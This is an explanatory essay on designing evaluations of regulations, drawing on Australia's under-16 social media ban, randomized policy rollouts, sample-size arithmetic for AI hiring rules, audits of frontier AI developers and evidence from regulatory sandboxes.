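Australia collected baseline data before its minimum age for social media took effect. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, and since 10 December 2025 platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children and their parents in the weeks before that date. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for five surveys over two years, tracking software on some participants' phones, and links to school test results and medical records where families consent.

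eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares that baseline with answers from about 1,000 of the families in March and April 2026.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

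Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The survey also asked children why they still had accounts, and half of those who did said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The early results are therefore better evidence of weak compliance than of what happens to children who leave social media. eSafety still has concerns about five platforms' compliance.

Companies may act before a law starts, which makes a late baseline misleading. eSafety had been telling platforms since August 2025 to prepare to remove accounts, so some may have begun removing them before the survey. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by funding the first survey when they pass the law, or by using records already kept for another purpose.

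A larger weakness of the Australian design is that the law took effect for every child in the country on the same day, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. Teenagers' wellbeing changes as they grow up, regardless of the law. eSafety will compare children who gave up their accounts with those who kept them, but the two groups probably differed before the law. eSafety expects to show whether the law contributed to a change but doubts it can show that the law alone caused one.

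### Create a comparison

Staggered start dates can make a law's effects easier to measure. When Mexico introduced cash payments to poor rural families in the late 1990s, it chose 506 villages for a study. Families in 320 villages picked at random from these began receiving money in 1998, and families in the rest began about a year and a half later, so researchers could compare the two groups in the meantime.

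One objection to phasing in a law by lottery is that it treats people unequally. Greenstone replies that governments often cannot reach everyone at once, and that a lottery is then more transparent than a choice by politicians. American courts have allowed such differences. In *Aguayo v. Richardson*, a 1973 case about trials of welfare rules in New York, Judge Henry Friendly wrote that equal protection does not force a state to "do nothing or plunge into statewide action". An AI law could extend its duties to another third of employers every six months, in an order set by the last digit of their tax numbers. Some applicants would wait a year longer than others for protection, but the EU's postponement makes all applicants wait 16 months and provides no comparison group.

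**Thresholds.** A rule that applies above a certain score or size lets researchers compare cases just above and just below that threshold. After Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up hazardous waste in 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency had money for 400 sites. It scored 690 candidate sites for danger and chose those above 28.5 out of 100. Greenstone and Justin Gallagher compared house prices near sites on either side of the cut-off and found that the clean-ups raised prices little, if at all.

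Firms can spoil this comparison by staying below the threshold, for example by keeping to 49 employees when a law covers those with 50 or more. Legislators can prevent this by basing coverage on the size each firm reported before the bill became public. The site scores were harder to manipulate because the agency chose its cut-off after it had drawn up the list.

**Different rules for similar firms.** In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended price limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall) for about 1,000 companies. It chose every third name on a ranked list and kept the limits for the rest. The results persuaded it to drop the limits for everyone in 2007. It brought back a narrower version after the financial crisis, which suggests that results from calm markets may not hold in a panic.

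None of those companies gave consent. Abramowicz and colleagues argue that doctors need a patient's consent because treatment touches the patient's body, whereas a government that may impose a rule on everybody may also impose it on some. Others object that testing rules without consent uses people as a means of gathering information. But if consent were required, governments would learn mostly about deregulation, because firms would volunteer to test looser rules but seldom stricter ones.

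Even when a law is the same for everyone, its enforcement can vary through random inspections. California's workplace safety agency inspects some firms in dangerous industries at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more in the inspected firms, with no sign of lost jobs.

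A regulator can inspect a small random sample of firms alongside its ordinary investigations. An agency that waits for complaints may receive almost none, as New York City did under its hiring law, and inspecting only the firms people complain about cannot show how common violations are. Businesses complain that random inspections burden firms that have done nothing wrong, but keeping the sample small limits that burden.

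### Choose the right unit

Researchers also have to decide whether to assign rules to people, firms, industries or places. Abramowicz and colleagues recommend the smallest unit at which the rule has little effect on the comparison group. If a costly rule applies to only half the firms in an industry, the other firms may gain customers and change their behaviour, so assigning whole industries can be better.

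Many employers buy the same hiring software, so a rule that covers only some of them can also affect the others. If half of a vendor's customers must have their tool tested, the vendor may fix it for all of them. Applicants would benefit, but the difference between covered and uncovered employers would shrink, and a comparison of the two would underestimate the law's effect. Assigning the rule by vendor avoids this but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

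Having few places to compare causes the same difficulty. The Policymaker's *Driving regulatory reform* describes how the environment regulator in New South Wales tried four ways of reducing cigarette litter with 16 councils. Giving smokers a sense of ownership of clean areas worked best, and the result shaped the state's guidelines. The researchers had only 16 councils to compare, however many smokers they watched.

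### How many firms a study needs

Suppose that without a law 10% of employers would use software that fails a standard check for wrongful rejections, and that the law would cut this to 5%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, which is the significance level. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is the study's power. Those choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

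(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

A study would therefore need about 430 employers under the law and 430 outside it. That is feasible in any large city or state. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more employers.

| Failure rate without the law | Failure rate with the law | Employers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
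| 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |

The middle row also shows how poor compliance makes a law's effect harder to detect. If only half the employers obey a law that would halve their failure rate, the average rate falls to 7.5% instead of 5%, and the study needs more than four times as many employers. Enforcing a law properly among a few hundred employers can therefore provide better evidence of its effects than enforcing it loosely among thousands.

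### When there are only a dozen companies

This method fails for laws on the most capable AI models because so few companies develop them. Suppose a law covers 12 developers for three years, or 36 developer-years, and nobody records a serious incident. If each developer had an 8% chance of an incident each year, the chance of seeing none would be 0.92³⁶, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers cannot rule out an annual rate of up to about 8% per developer, or roughly one incident a year across all 12.

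Showing that the rate was below 1% would take almost 300 developer-years without an incident, or about 25 years. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take 36 years of records before the law and another 36 after it. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the developers' risks are independent and that the technology stays the same.

Regulators can still learn from other kinds of evidence, which answer narrower questions.

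Investigators can find out why a particular failure happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and recommends changes, though it cannot make rules or fine anyone. A similar inquiry into the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face could establish which of OpenAI's controls failed, but not how often such controls fail elsewhere.

Auditors can get a large sample from a single company. If a developer promises to monitor its internal agents, an auditor can check 300 randomly chosen agent runs. If all 300 were monitored, the auditor can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of runs go unmonitored. This tests whether the company keeps its promise, but a separate inquiry is needed to show whether the monitoring would catch anything.

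Testers can attack a safeguard thousands of times. If 3,000 attacks of one type all fail, that type's success rate is probably below 0.1%. Real attackers will look for types that the testers left out, so regulators should let outsiders choose some of the attacks.

Near-miss reports give analysts more events to study than accidents do. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report dangerous situations. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. As with the EU's incident reports, a rising count is hard to interpret, but analysts can still look for repeated causes. California's rules would miss most near misses because they mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

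### Collect reports in one format

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, American lenders have reported every loan application since 1990 in a standard form that includes the decision and the applicant's race. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston used these reports in the early 1990s and asked local lenders for 38 more items of information about a sample of applications. Lenders had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants. The economists estimated that lenders would have refused about 20% of white applicants in the same circumstances.

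Critics of the original figures were right that the public data left out credit history and so could not separate discrimination from differences in risk. The Boston study suggests that a regulator can fill such gaps with less paperwork by requiring a short form from everyone and collecting detailed data from a sample. For hiring software, the short form could report how many people in each group applied, how many of them the software rejected and how many of those rejections a person reversed. If New York City had required such a form, researchers would not have had to search individual websites for audits.

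### Pay somebody independent

Greenstone observes that people who run a programme rarely conclude that it has failed, and recommends paying outside researchers and publishing the data with names removed. He later took part in an experiment on a closely related problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. A central fund paid the auditors, the regulator assigned them at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors reported more honestly and the factories cut their pollution. New York City's employers still choose and pay their own bias auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

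Regulators may argue that outsiders are slow and know less about the law. eSafety leads and pays for the Australian evaluation itself so it can use the findings while enforcing the rules. It admits that some families may give the answers they think a government body wants. To protect the study's independence, it works with Stanford University and 11 academic advisers, who are free to publish their own analyses. eSafety can check their drafts for factual errors and confidential material but cannot stop publication.

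Evaluating a law usually costs little compared with complying with it. If 2,000 employers each spend $20,000 a year on compliance, a $400,000 study costs 1% of their combined spending for one year.

### Publish before the review date

Australia's review is due slightly before the evidence will be complete. The government must review the law within two years of its start, by December 2027. eSafety will run its last survey in November and December 2027 and expects to publish its final report in early 2028. The reviewers will have interim results, but they may have to choose between waiting and reporting without the complete evidence. eSafety also expects to lose about half its sample of families at each survey, so the later results will rest on fewer people.

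Other governments acted much earlier. Before the Australian duties applied, Indonesia issued a regulation on children's online accounts in March 2025, and Brazil passed a law that September requiring platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to a parent's. Denmark's government announced in November 2025 that it had a majority for a minimum age of 15. France's National Assembly voted for the same age in January 2026, seven weeks after the Australian start date and about six months before the first results. The evaluation can still help these countries amend their rules, although eSafety cautions that it will show only how one law worked in Australia, not whether age limits work in general.

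A good study may also fail to change policy. Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that interest groups form around an experiment before the evidence arrives, and that each side then uses new findings to reopen the negotiation. Legislators can weaken those groups by deciding in advance what will follow from each result, which Abramowicz and colleagues call a self-executing experiment. A statute might, for example, extend annual audits to all employers if the audits cut wrongful rejections by at least a fifth, and end them otherwise. A later legislature could override the clause, but it would have to do so openly.

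Greenstone proposes a broader version, in which an independent board must assess every regulation by a set date. If the board misses the date, the regulation lapses, and if the regulation proves worthwhile, it expands automatically. Like a sunset clause, this could end a useful rule by accident. Abramowicz and colleagues also suggest requiring agencies to explain in writing why they did not run a trial, which would be easier to add to existing procedures.

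### What regulatory sandboxes have measured

Regulatory sandboxes such as Utah's already resemble trials, but studies of the most closely researched one, Britain's, mainly measured whether firms attracted money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that sandbox, the first, in 2015 for financial technology. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

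*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) measured how the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox affected fintech funding. The authority admitted 118 firms in five groups between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. Entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15%, or $700,000. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which suggests that investors treated admission as a sign of quality. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also finds that participants were more likely to survive and to file patents.

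Hellmann and colleagues are less sure that the sandbox itself helped. Its participants did better than similar firms outside, but no better than they had done before entering. This suggests that the authority picked stronger firms. But Hellmann and colleagues also found that more start-ups entered an industry, and raised more money, after one of its firms had joined the sandbox.

The two studies disagree about the benefit to participants, and neither measures whether customers were safer. Cornelli and colleagues write that the scheme was too new for them to judge its effects on consumers or financial stability. The selection rules would complicate any such study, because applicants had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit consumers, need the regulator's help, and have a test plan and safeguards ready. A low complaint rate among these firms would therefore be weak evidence about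 ordinary firms. Wang and Yang found the same problem in China's pilots.

AI sandboxes could avoid some of this. A regulator could choose firms by lottery when more qualify than it can supervise, as some American school districts do with school places. But 118 firms are far too few to detect even a halving of a 10% failure rate, so it would be better to randomise customers within each firm. A bank testing an AI loan adviser could send 1,000 customers to the software and 1,000 to its staff, then compare errors and complaints. Utah's prescription pilots already measure how often doctors agree with the software, but they do not assign patients at random. Customers should be able to refuse, and some will, so researchers would have to compare the groups as originally assigned, including the people who refused.

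South Korea's experience shows how difficult it can be to turn trials into rules. The country has run sandboxes since 2019, now across six ministries and eight sectors. Yun (2026) reports in *Care Robots* that applications to the information technology sandbox fell from 110 to 67 in two years. Officials repeatedly approved similar projects when they could have changed the rule that required approval. They also missed the 30-day legal deadline for decisions, in some cases by more than a year, because ministries disagreed.

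According to the patent attorney 권은구 (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, the government issued common guidelines in 2025 in response to excessive conditions, unclear measures of success and slow changes to the law. In August 2026 the National Assembly turned one kind of trial into a general rule. Companies developing AI to detect telephone fraud or steer delivery robots had needed a sandbox permit to use unaltered recordings of people. Under the amended privacy law, which takes effect six months after its promulgation, any developer may use lawfully collected personal data if anonymous data will not do, the purpose serves the public and the privacy commission approves the application.

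Trials of this kind also affect people who never applied to join. In May 2026 the government let a company collect video from trauma rooms, where many patients are unconscious, and ask the patients for consent afterwards. 권은구 argues that such trials should test access limits, error handling and the conditions for stopping as carefully as the technology. 권은구 also argues that regulators should publish failures and the reasons for ending a trial as well as successes.
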